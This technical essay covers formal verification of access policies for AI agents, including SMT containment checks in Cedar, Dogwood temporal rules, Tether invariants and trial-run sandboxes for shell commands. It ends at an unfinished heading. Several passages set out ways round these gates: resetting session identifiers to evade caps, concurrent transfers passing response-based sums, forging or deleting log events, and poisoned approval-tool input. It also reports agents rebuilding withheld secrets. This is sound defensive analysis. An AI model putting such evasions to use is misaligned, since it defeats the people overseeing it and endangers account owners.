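Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example that is easy to get wrong. A company's finance managers may issue payments in business hours only. The invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. We can describe a request by four variables: $m$ (the requester is a finance manager), $a$ (the invoice has approval), $n$ (the request comes from the corporate network) and $t$ (the hour of the day). If business hours run from 9 to 17, a correct policy is

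$$\mathrm{Old}:\quad m \;\wedge\; 9 \le t < 17 \;\wedge\; (a \vee n).$$

Suppose someone rewrites the policy as two separate rules, one for approved invoices and one for the network exception:

$$\mathrm{New}:\quad (m \wedge 9 \le t < 17 \wedge a) \;\vee\; (m \wedge n).$$

The new version may look tidier, and it is valid code. To find out whether it grants anything extra, the administrator can run a containment query: is there a request that the new policy allows and the old one denied? An SMT solver answers this by trying to make $\mathrm{New} \wedge \neg\mathrm{Old}$ true. It searches over the true-or-false parts and uses arithmetic to discard combinations that no number satisfies, such as $t < 17$ together with $t \ge 22$. Here it can return

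$$m = \text{true},\quad n = \text{true},\quad a = \text{false},\quad t = 22.$$

This is a counterexample. A manager in the office at ten in the evening can pay an invoice that nobody has approved, because the exception for the network now lifts the restriction on hours too. To fix this, the policy's author adds the condition on hours to the second rule. Any request that the repaired policy allows then has a manager, a permitted hour, and either an approval or the corporate network, so the old policy allows it too. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values of the variables make it true.

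The same method works for larger policies. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request $r$ consists of who is asking, for which action, on which resource and in what circumstances. Cedar allows it if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. If the permits are $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and the forbids are $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the policy becomes the formula

$$\mathrm{Allow}_P(r) \iff \bigvee_i p_i(r) \;\wedge\; \neg \bigvee_j f_j(r),$$

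and the containment query asks whether some $r$ satisfies $\mathrm{Allow}_{P'}(r) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Allow}_P(r)$. Progent puts this question to a solver whenever a model proposes new permissions during a task. A company can also run it each time an employee edits a policy, before the edit takes effect.

### What "unsatisfiable" certifies

The invoice example has only 192 possible requests (24 hours and three yes-or-no facts), so a tester could try them all. Real policies also compare amounts, file names and group memberships, which creates far too many possible requests to test individually. An answer of "unsatisfiable" still covers all of them.

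The query certifies that the new policy allows nothing that the old one denied. But the old policy may already have been wrong, and the gate may receive false information about where a request comes from. A new policy that denies everything would also pass, so the administrator should also check whether the old policy allowed anything that the new one denies.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* has an example in which only the reverse query reveals the mistake. In a photo-sharing application, users may view their own photos and any public image file. Let $o$ mean that the user owns the photo, $i$ that it is an image file and $p$ that it is private. The original policy is $o \vee (i \wedge \neg p)$. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files, which together mean $(o \vee i) \wedge \neg p$. The new policy allows nothing extra, but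 the reverse query has a solution with $o$ and $p$ both true, because owners can no longer view their own private photos. If the developer instead attaches the exception for private files only to the permit for image files, neither query has a solution, so the two policies are equivalent.

An analyser can also look for faults within one policy. If $p_i(r)$ is unsatisfiable by itself, the permit has contradictory conditions and never applies. If it becomes unsatisfiable only when the solver adds the condition that no forbid applies, the forbids cancel the permit completely. AWS's tool reports both faults, along with permits that duplicate others and kinds of request that the policy always denies.

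Policies in some languages don't always contain enough information for the solver to reach an answer. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which can check, for example, admission rules for Kubernetes, a system that manages server clusters. CEL policies may call custom functions that the solver has no definition for. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the verifier returns "Inconclusive". Cedar's designers restricted their language to avoid this. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Cedar*, the language's design keeps analysis sound, complete and decidable, so that an algorithm can always reach the right answer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Cedar has no loops and its policies are much simpler than general programs.

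### From Zelkova to Greenlight

Amazon first applied this kind of analysis to permissions in its own cloud. Its tool Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translated AWS's identity and access management policies into SMT formulas, as Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) note in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. AWS uses automated reasoning to determine who can reach a customer's resources and whether a storage bucket is open to the internet, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. The bucket check is roughly a containment query with a fixed bound, which tests whether the policy allows any request from outside the group of people who should have access.

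AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023 and its analyser in June 2025. The analyser's core is a compiler, written in Lean, that turns Cedar policies into SMT formulas. AWS proved the compiler sound and complete (free of false alarms).

AWS adds that the results exactly match how policies behave in production, which is more than the proofs show. They cover a formal model of Cedar, while a separate Rust program makes the decisions. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), engineers check that the two match through rigorous testing. That is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that they match for every request.

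NVIDIA, the chip maker, adopted the method for OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes, or isolated environments. OpenShell checks an agent's network requests from outside the sandbox and can let the agent use a web service to read data but not to write it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduced a policy prover in September 2026 to handle permission changes in long-running agents. These agents may need more access partway through a task, and someone has to judge what the change would allow. The prover encodes the policy for Z3, an SMT solver, and runs containment queries. NVIDIA says the prover is meant to verify the permissions that a policy grants. The proofs don't cover how an agent uses those permissions, so an agent allowed to write to a code repository could still write something harmful there.

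In November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell would move its policies from YAML to Cedar. YAML is a general data format with no logical meaning of its own, so NVIDIA's engineers had to work out how to express the policies in logic. Cedar comes with a translation into logic that AWS has already proved correct. Raman's reasons for the move are that an algorithm can always compare two Cedar policies, that Cedar is an open standard, and that it offers a path to temporal policies, which include rules about earlier actions. Such rules can make a policy much harder to analyse.

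In December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service for governing agents. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any path to resources beyond the agent's approved access. After people approve the policy, a gateway outside the agent enforces it on every tool call. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who considers checking the rules themselves a real advance, but not the gateway, which he regards as nothing new. Dickson says the solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

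The launch publicity promised "mathematical certainty". *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports AWS chief executive Matt Garman's argument that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. This is about right ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$) if errors are independent and a single one spoils the task. But the proofs cover only errors that break a rule. Booking a flight for the wrong day may not break any rule, and when the gateway blocks a bad call, the agent still has to find a correct one.

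According to Dickson, AWS's documentation is more careful than its publicity. The proofs assume that tools correctly report what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule that uses one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, and some checks end without an answer. The access analysis covers only the gateway the customer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different one.

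### What the solver can't know

Dickson says that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not that it is the right rulebook. The solver can't prove the latter because the owner's intention isn't among its inputs. In the invoice example, the solver exposed the mistake only because it had a correct policy to compare with. If the company had started with the mistaken version and later corrected it, the same two queries would show that the correction grants nothing new and that managers have lost the ability to pay unapproved invoices at ten in the evening. Both results would be true, but neither would show which policy the company wanted.

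Millstone and colleagues describe the limits of static analysis in an appendix. Their system places a checkpoint between an agent and a company's data, and uses Cedar to decide which requests to allow. An analyser can find conflicts and rules that never take effect, but it can't determine whether a valid policy captures what the organisation wants, or whether a pattern for masking secrets will catch them all. It also can't predict what an agent may work out from the data it is still allowed to see. In their experiments, agents gave four answers containing an exact protected value that the checkpoint had withheld and they had reconstructed from other information.

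The analysis also covers only the part of a policy that the solver has a formula for. Besides allowing or denying requests, the checkpoint removes fields from the results, such as a customer's address. Cedar's analyser would report two policies as equivalent if they allow exactly the same requests, even if they show the agent different fields. Proving that one such policy reveals no more than another would first require a formal definition of field removal, which Millstone and colleagues leave as future work.

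### Translating ordinary language into rules

AWS's Ruba Borno said at the launch that Greenlight lets customers "write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them", as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. Before the rules can be enforced, a language model has to translate them into code, and that code can be valid but have the wrong meaning.

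The Planetarium benchmark provided an early measurement of this for translation into the planning language PDDL, and it is the source of the low figures that Dantas and colleagues cite. Output from OpenAI's GPT-4o was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

Models have improved greatly since then, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in September 2026. They gave models 375 access requirements, each with a schema (a list of the types of user, resource and action that the policy may mention), and allowed one attempt at writing a Cedar policy for each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 always did, but only about a third of the policies were correct.

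They judged correctness with a set of checks for each requirement. Let $\mathrm{sem}(P)$ be the set of requests that a policy $P$ allows, $R$ a short reference policy and $D$ the kind of request that the check concerns. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow, and a floor specifies what it must allow:

$$\text{Ceiling: } \mathrm{sem}(P) \cap D \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(R) \qquad\quad \text{Floor: } \mathrm{sem}(R) \cap D \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P)$$

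For the invoices, a ceiling could be that nobody issues payments outside business hours, and a floor could be that managers can pay approved invoices during those hours. Other checks require only that the policy allow at least one request of a certain kind, so that the work remains possible. Each check is a containment query or close to one, and a solver decides it.

A policy counted as wrong if it failed even one check, and on average both models' policies passed more than 70% of their checks. That average doesn't make the policies secure, since one failed ceiling may be all an attacker needs. But the requirements were probably harder than many everyday rules, because they were designed to combine restrictions with exceptions. The checks also came from an AI-assisted system, and mistakes in them would distort the scores.

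Other results from 2026 are much better, partly because they measure something easier:

| Task | Correct means | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems into PDDL, GPT-4o | Same meaning as the reference | 24.8% |
| Requirements into Cedar, GPT-6 Astra | Passes every check | 33.6% |
| Requirements into Cedar, Claude Opus 5 | Passes every check | 30.7% |
| Requirements into Cedar, direct generation in the AutoCedar study | Allows exactly the same requests as the reference | 66.0% |
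| Single sentences into access rules | Identical to a human annotation | 30–64% |
| The same single sentences | Faithful to the sentence | 95.7% |

The last two rows come from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026). They describe the same output, but differ so much because a sentence can have several good translations and the annotator wrote down only one. Even if each sentence has the higher figure's 95.7% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 20-sentence policy is entirely right only about 42% of the time.

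Models translate requirements much better when they are trained on one company's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on verified policies from many fields, and the best reached 48.0% on the 375 requirements. For a single invented organisation with a fixed schema, a model trained on about a thousand cases solved nearly all new combinations of requirements. A company with stable systems may therefore get far better translations than the general figures suggest, if it has enough correct policies to train on.

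### Reviewing the rules and asking questions

A person can compare a rule with its source sentence more easily than a whole policy with a whole document, so AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, splits the review into pieces. A model proposes the vocabulary and then a small condition for each sentence. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece alongside its source sentence. The system calculates floors and ceilings from the approved pieces, and the model writes a policy to fit them. If the policy fails, a solver returns a counterexample and the model tries again.

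AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model generated the policy directly. The difference was larger on requests that Vatsa and colleagues derived from documents about healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 of 270 of these requests correctly, while direct generation decided 109 of 253 correctly. AutoCedar's score excludes another 46 requests that its vocabulary couldn't express.

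The reviewer can still miss a mistake, and a mistake in the vocabulary is especially hard to detect later. In one of the paper's examples, a musician uses a web application to let band members download an album. If the vocabulary only gives some users the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. No later check can reveal this mistake, because they all use the same vocabulary. The right vocabulary links each album to its band and each band to its members.

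Documents also leave things out, so AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether a list of permitted cases is complete when the text doesn't make this clear. The answer determines what happens to every request of that kind that isn't on the list. But the system can only prompt the reviewer about gaps it detects, and some instructions have no precise meaning to clarify. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda, also quoted by CBINEWS, gives the example of telling an agent to use good judgement with upset customers. Someone has to interpret that instruction, unlike a refund limit set by a finance department.

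A language model's review of what a policy means is again only as reliable as the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) separates the two kinds of check. Ordinary code checks a generated Cedar policy's syntax, whether it fits the schema and whether its rules contradict each other. A language model judges whether the policy matches the instructions. The code would accept the mistaken invoice policy, so only the language model could catch the error.

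### Test cases and invariants

An administrator can also write down some requests with the answers they should get, and run them against the policy. This requires no formal logic, but the result depends heavily on the choice of requests. In an evaluation of Text2NGAC, an earlier translation system, five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors deliberately planted in correct policies. Greenlight lets a team see which recorded tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked. This can reveal false alarms in everyday work, but the records contain only what agents have already done, and an attacker may try something new.

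A solver can choose more useful test cases. If two translations of the same sentence differ, a containment query in each direction will find a request on which they disagree. The owner can then decide whether to allow that request, for example whether a manager should be able to pay an unapproved invoice at ten in the evening. This is far easier than comparing two formulas, but it won't reveal a mistake that both translations share.

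Invariants go further because they cover all requests at once. The owner states a condition that any acceptable policy must meet, and a solver tries to prove that the policy meets it. In Google's example, a policy decides which workloads may run on a company's servers, and the invariant is that no request succeeds unless it has an approval or comes from an administrator. The draft policy violates this invariant because one of its rules admits every privileged workload to production. The verifier finds the violation and returns a request that exploits it. Other designs also prove invariants. For example, the policy engine *Tether* (2026) comes with computer-checked ones.

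An invariant is usually much shorter than the policy, so people are less likely to get it wrong. But it can still fail to express what they meant, and Google's invariant would also hold for a policy that rejected everything. Combining ceilings with floors rules out such a policy. The policy may still allow or deny any request that the floors don't require it to allow and the ceilings don't require it to deny. In AutoCedar, these are the requests that the original document didn't settle, and the proof is valid either way.

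## Rules that depend on earlier actions

A solver can compare two Cedar policies over all possible requests because Cedar's answer to a request doesn't depend on earlier actions. Many ordinary business rules do. For example, a rule might let an agent sell shares only after someone has approved the sale, make at most three transfers, or send at most 5,000 dollars in total.

### Why a gate needs memory

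A gate without memory computes its answer $D(r)$ from the request $r$ alone, so it gives identical requests the same answer. If an agent requests the same 2,000-dollar transfer three times under a total cap of 5,000 dollars, the gate should allow the first two and deny the third, but it can only allow all three or none. Similarly, it cannot allow three identical calls and deny the fourth, as a limit of three calls requires. The same problem arises when a sale is permitted only after approval. If two runs end in the same request to sell, but only one includes an approval, the gate must either allow the unapproved sale or deny the approved one.

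A gate that keeps no history can still enforce rules that depend on earlier actions if other software keeps the history and passes the gate a summary. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* calls Cedar "stateless by design" and notes that developers often pair it with a store of facts about users and resources. *OpenKedge* (2026) adds facts about recent events to the context of each Cedar request. One of its rules forbids an agent from changing an item if a person has edited it in the last hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8.

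The part of such a rule that depends on earlier actions is then ordinary code outside the policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this code is hard to audit or reuse and that developers have to rewrite it for each application. It proposes temporal logic as a common language for such rules.

### Previous, once and since

Past-time temporal logic adds operators about earlier events to ordinary logic. Number the events of a run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $n \models \varphi$ if the statement $\varphi$ is true at event $n$. The three basic operators are:

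$$
\begin{aligned}
n \models \mathrm{Previous}\,\varphi &\iff n > 1 \;\wedge\; n-1 \models \varphi\\
n \models \mathrm{Once}\,\varphi &\iff \exists j \le n:\; j \models \varphi\\
n \models \varphi\;\mathrm{Since}\;\psi &\iff \exists j \le n:\; j \models \psi \;\wedge\; \forall k\,(j < k \le n):\; k \models \varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

The last one means that $\psi$ was true at some point and $\varphi$ has been true at every event after it.

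Read literally, these definitions require a search through the whole history at every step. A monitor can avoid this by storing its last verdicts. Write $\varphi_n$ for the truth value of $\varphi$ at event $n$, and let every stored value start as false. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Previous}_n &= \varphi_{n-1}\\
\mathrm{Once}_n &= \varphi_n \vee \mathrm{Once}_{n-1}\\
\mathrm{Since}_n &= \psi_n \vee (\varphi_n \wedge \mathrm{Since}_{n-1}).
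\end{aligned}
$$

The rule for Since holds because the event that made $\psi$ true is either the current one or an earlier one. If it is the current one, there is nothing more to check. If it is earlier, the Since condition must have held at the previous event, and $\varphi$ must be true now.

Suppose each approval is good for one transfer. The gate stores one bit for "no transfer since an approval" and allows a transfer only if the bit was true just before the request:

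| Request | Bit before | Answer | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | False | Deny | False |
| Approval | False | Allow | True |
| Balance lookup | True | Allow | True |
| Transfer | True | Allow | False |
| Transfer | False | Deny | False |

Even after a million events, the gate stores only this bit and updates it once per event. A formula with $k$ temporal operators requires $k$ bits, so the monitor is a security automaton with at most $2^k$ states. A rule of the form "allow this action only if the past satisfies $\varphi$" is always a safety property, because a forbidden request breaks the rule at an identifiable moment.

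Real rules also contain times and data, which take more memory. To check for "an approval within the last hour", the gate must store the time of the latest approval. If the approval has to match a particular stock and number of shares, the gate must store a separate time for each approved combination. A limit of three calls in any five minutes requires the times of the last three calls. A cap on spending in any five minutes requires every payment in that window, because payments leave the window at different times, whereas a cap on total spending since the start requires only the running total.

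The extended language is called metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" refers to the time limits, and "first-order" refers to the statements about data values. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses it with an existing monitor called MonPoly. LeanGuard uses the three basic operators with time windows.

### Dogwood

AWS released the policy language Dogwood as open source in August 2026. It extends Cedar, so every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and AWS's service AgentCore enforces both on agents' tool calls. A Dogwood rule can contain a temporal condition about earlier events in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples of each:

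| Operator | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event occurred in the time window | Transfer money only to an account that the agent has looked up in the last hour |
| `since within` | A condition has held since an event in the window | One transfer per approval |
| `count` | How many matching events the window contains | At most three transfers in five minutes |
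| `sum` | The total of one field over those events | Transfers in five minutes stay below 3,000 |

The first operator is Once with a time limit. AWS uses it in a rule for selling shares. For a stock $s$ and a number of shares $q$, the rule amounts to

$$\text{permit } \mathrm{Sell}(s, q) \;\text{ if }\; \mathrm{Once}_{\le 1\text{h}}\; \mathrm{ApproveSale}(s, q,\ \text{approved} = \text{true}).$$

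Suppose that at 10:00 the approval tool approves the sale of 100 shares of a stock. At 10:40 the agent can sell 100 shares of that stock, but not 101. It can sell another 100 at 10:50, because the approval is still less than an hour old and the rule doesn't cancel it after a sale. It can't sell any at 11:05. An owner who wants to allow only one sale per approval needs to use `since` in the rule.

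Cedar still makes the decision and still keeps no record of earlier actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field of the Cedar request's context. When the agent asks to sell, the interpreter searches the event history for a matching approval and fills in the field, which Cedar then evaluates like any other information in the request. OpenKedge works in much the same way, but Dogwood's users write the historical condition in the policy itself.

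AgentCore logs three kinds of event: a request when it authorises a call, a response when the tool returns successfully, and an error when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. The rule for selling shares has to match a response, because only the response contains the answer "approved". In other rules, the author can choose which kind of event to match, and can easily choose the wrong one.

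### Three transfers at once

InfoQ recounts an example from AWS's announcement. An agent may transfer at most 5,000 dollars, and three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any of them has settled. One version of the rule adds up responses and the other adds up requests. Suppose both also count the transfer under consideration:

| Transfer | Total from responses | Answer | Total from requests | Answer |
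|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | Allow | 2,000 | Allow |
| Second | 2,000 | Allow | 4,000 | Allow |
| Third | 2,000 | Allow | 6,000 | Deny |

The first version lets 6,000 dollars leave the account, because no transfer has produced a response yet and each one looks like the first. The second version stops at 4,000. The policies differ by a single word, and they give the same answers in any test that waits for each transfer to finish before starting the next. Such a test would miss the problem, which matters because agents often send several tool calls at once.

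Adding up requests works only if the gate records each request before it checks the next one. If two copies of the gate read the same log at the same moment, each could approve a transfer that the other hasn't counted. Counting requests can also raise false alarms, because a transfer that the gate approved but the bank rejected still counts towards the cap.

Matching earlier requests doesn't always work, though. AgentCore includes the current request in the history it evaluates, so a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last transfer request would match the request being checked and block every transfer. AWS's version matches the last response instead. Its rule for one transfer per approval also looks for completed transfers. Under either rule, as with the first spending cap, two transfers sent together would both pass before either had completed. AWS tells developers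 to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it, but a hijacked agent can ignore that advice. LeanGuard closes this gap by treating a single-use operation as used as soon as it dispatches the call.

### Trusting the history

A gate that checks earlier actions is only as reliable as its log of them. InfoQ lists the requirements in Dogwood's repository for building such a system: trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for actions and fields, durable storage, and strict separation between customers. AWS offers the open-source interpreter only for exploring and testing the language, so a company that wants to run Dogwood outside AgentCore has to build all this itself.

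The effect of a missing log entry depends on the rule. If the gate loses the record of an approval, it denies a sale that it should have allowed. If it loses the record of a transfer, it undercounts the agent's spending and may allow a payment above the cap. Forged events have the opposite effect. An attacker would therefore add a false approval to sell shares, or delete transfer records to exceed a cap.

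An attacker may not need access to the log. The rule for selling shares relies on the approval tool's output, so if that tool takes its answer from an email, whoever can write the email can approve the sale. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that the more a rule uses details of the history, the more it depends on text that an attacker may have written. AWS's rule about looking up an account before paying it has a similar limit. It stops a transfer to an invented account number, but not a transfer to the wrong customer if an attacker has tricked the agent into looking up that customer first.

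AgentCore also keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can reset the running total to zero by starting a new session. With a cap of 5,000 dollars and transfers of 2,000, a caller can move 4,000 dollars in each session and 40,000 in ten. AWS says that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. It can serve as a security control only if trusted software outside the agent sets the identifier. Rules that require an earlier approval are safer, because a new session contains no approvals and the gate denies the action.

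The history also resets when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy. AgentCore invalidates the open sessions and rejects their next request, so the agent has to start a new session, in which its earlier spending no longer counts.

Time windows weaken a cap further. In AWS's example, transfers in any five minutes must stay below 3,000, so an agent can send two transfers of 1,000 every five minutes, or about 24,000 an hour. AgentCore accepts windows of at most 24 hours, so a cap of 5,000 dollars in total becomes a cap of 5,000 dollars in any 24 hours of one session. The logic doesn't require a window, since a lifetime total takes only one stored number. But windows limit how much history the service has to search, and InfoQ reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the log. AgentCore also allows at most three temporal operators per policy and 25 temporal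 policies per engine. A limit shared by several agents would need a history common to all of them.

### What analysis loses

AWS chose Cedar for AgentCore partly because automated reasoning can analyse it. AWS argued in May 2026 that governing agents at scale requires policies that are easier to reason about than the agents themselves. Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

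With temporal conditions, a containment query has to ask whether the new policy allows some request $r$ that the old one denies after some history $H$:

$$\exists H\; \exists r:\; \mathrm{Allow}_{P'}(r, H) \;\wedge\; \neg\mathrm{Allow}_P(r, H).$$

Although the history can have any length, the question is still decidable if the rules use only the basic operators on a fixed list of events, because each policy is then a finite automaton and an algorithm can search all pairs of states. Agentproof's rules are of this kind. Xavier and colleagues report that "this action never occurs" needs two states, that "this holds until that occurs" needs three, and that the monitor does a constant amount of work per event. But these rules can't require an approval to match the stock and the number of shares. Full first-order temporal logic can express that requirement, but no algorithm answers the question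 for every policy written in it.

Administrators could still get some results for Dogwood in principle. Cedar receives each temporal condition as a field in the context, so a solver could let that field be either true or false. A proof that nobody outside the finance department can sell shares would then hold for every history. The solver could not prove that no sale happens without an approval. It would also raise false alarms, because it would treat "approved within one hour" and "approved within two hours" as unrelated facts, although the first implies the second.

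*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave up static analysis to express more precise rules. For each task, a language model writes a policy that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then lets it send money only to a sender and for an amount from that list. The policy should take both from the same transaction, or an attacker who had paid one cent could receive the largest amount on the list. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton and stores the automaton's current states and the results of earlier calls, so it doesn't reread the history.

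Languages designed for static analysis often restrict conditions on data to simple equality, to keep questions about them decidable. Sapien checks its conditions only at run time, on actual values, so they can be arbitrary Python functions. Tiffany and colleagues tested whether a policy would allow any sequence of calls that carried out an attack, assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did.

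### Proofs about every history

Two systems from 2026 restore formal analysis for rules about sequences, each in a restricted case. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses a model checker to search the possible paths of an agent's plan for one that breaks a temporal rule. The agent must write its whole plan before acting, just as Agentproof requires a finished workflow. In one test, the agent worked as a security analyst, and one rule forbade it to disconnect a computer from the network without prior human approval. The researchers wrote unsafe variants of a safe plan by hand, and the model checker detected violations that rules about single calls don't naturally express.

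*Tether*, from Google DeepMind and others, proves facts about the policy itself, for sequences of actions of any length. Instead of searching a log, its gate keeps a summary of the history and updates it after each action. Part of the summary is a label $T$ for the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on the scale Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. When the agent reads a file with label $\ell$, the update is

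$$T := \max(T, \ell).$$

Suppose the policy allows a read only if $\ell \le \mathrm{Sensitive}$, and we want to prove that secret data never reaches the agent. The invariant is $T \le \mathrm{Sensitive}$. It holds at the start if the agent begins without secret data. If it holds before a permitted read, both $T$ and $\ell$ are at most Sensitive, so their maximum, which is the new value of $T$, is too. The same rule covers data received from the network, and no other action changes $T$. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of permitted actions.

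Tether proved seven such invariants for a policy with 24 rules. A language model searches for each proof and Lean checks it. If the policy is wrong, the model looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the forbidden state, and Lean can confirm that the sequence reaches it.

Labels also handle histories that are awkward to describe with Dogwood. Suppose an agent copies a sensitive file to a second file, copies that one to a third, and uploads the third. Tether passes the label to each copy, so one rule about uploads covers a chain of any length. Dogwood has no recursion, so its rule must spell out each step. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to four copies, the rule needs $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$ patterns, and none of them matches a chain of five copies. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the sensitive one, but it would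 also block harmless files.

Tether doesn't yet support counts or rate limits, so its proofs don't cover the 5,000-dollar cap. Nor do they make Dogwood policies analysable, and Tether's comparison of policy systems lists Dogwood as having no proofs about whole traces. (AWS's Greenlight may offer something closer if, as Dickson says, its solver searches the possible orders of tool calls.)

A cap needn't be hard to prove if the gate stores a running total. The total is another summary with a fixed update, and the invariant $total \le cap$ has the same proof as for the payment program that tests each amount before adding it. That proof treats the test and the addition as one step. A gate that adds an amount only when the response arrives separates the two steps, so all three transfers can pass the test before the gate adds any of them to the total.

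## Commands whose effects cannot be read from their text

A gate can add up payments because each payment request includes its amount. Many coding agents work through a shell, a program for typing commands that start other programs, and the text of a shell command often doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever steps the project's own Makefile lists under "clean". In one project the command deletes a build folder that the next build recreates, while in another the same command deletes the source code and its whole history.

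A gate that reads only the text has to guess or refuse. To find out how well it can guess, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's tool, and the tool also destroys a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. A language model then approved or blocked the commands, with different evidence each time:

| Evidence for the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
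|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a trial run, the approver prevented harm largely by refusing commands, including most of the harmless ones. Predicting the effects didn't reduce these refusals, because a prediction left the approver unsure. These tasks hide the harm on purpose, so the differences are probably larger than in ordinary work. On SABER, a benchmark with more varied kinds of harm, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with the system that uses trial runs, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems.

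### A small language or a trial run

One option is to replace the shell with a small language of actions with known effects, such as "copy this file there". Most of the gates described so far depend on tools of this kind. The policy can then refer to the source and the destination, but the agent loses the thousands of existing programs that a shell can start. AWS's Strands Box, which enforces Dogwood policies, is a compromise. As *Tether* describes it, the Box has its own shell, which records the files that its built-in commands read and write. It also runs other permitted programs, but doesn't record the files they read and write.

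The other option is to run the command on a disposable copy of the system, examine what it did, and only then apply the changes to the real system. This is a form of speculative execution, in which a computer does work before knowing whether the result will be kept. Copying a whole disk for every command would be too slow, so tools that take this approach use copy-on-write, which stores only the differences.

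*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents try, a Linux tool that keeps a command's file changes separate from the real files until they are committed or discarded. The command sees a file system made of two layers. The lower layer is the real file system, which the command can't change, and the upper layer starts as an empty temporary folder. If the command changes a file, the new version goes into the upper layer. If it deletes a file, a marker in the upper layer hides the original. When it reads a file, it gets the upper version if there is one and the real file otherwise, so it sees all its own changes. Try commits the changes by moving them from the upper layer to the real disk, or discards them by deleting the upper layer.

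Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on a one-line script, written by a language model, that was supposed to empty the folder containing it. The script first works out the folder's name. When it is started from certain places, that step fails and produces an empty name, so the script deletes everything the user is able to delete. With `try`, the user sees a list of changes beginning with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and chooses whether to apply them. Five other scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long to run with `try` as without it.

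The command runs only once, so the changes that pass the check are the ones that take effect. However, another program may alter the real files in the meantime. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which runs agents' tool calls early to save time, therefore checks before each commit that the data the call read is still current and that the call's changes still apply.

Discarding the copy undoes only the effects that stay inside it. *SPECMEM* (2026) allows a call to run before its check only if the call cannot cause an irreversible effect outside the copy. A call that is safe to repeat may still fail this criterion. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but a mistaken deletion is still a loss. Wu and colleagues switch off the network during the trial run and tell the approver about any attempted connections.

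The verdict also has to come before the commit, and from outside the agent. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, an existing system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm.

### How Tether reaches a verdict

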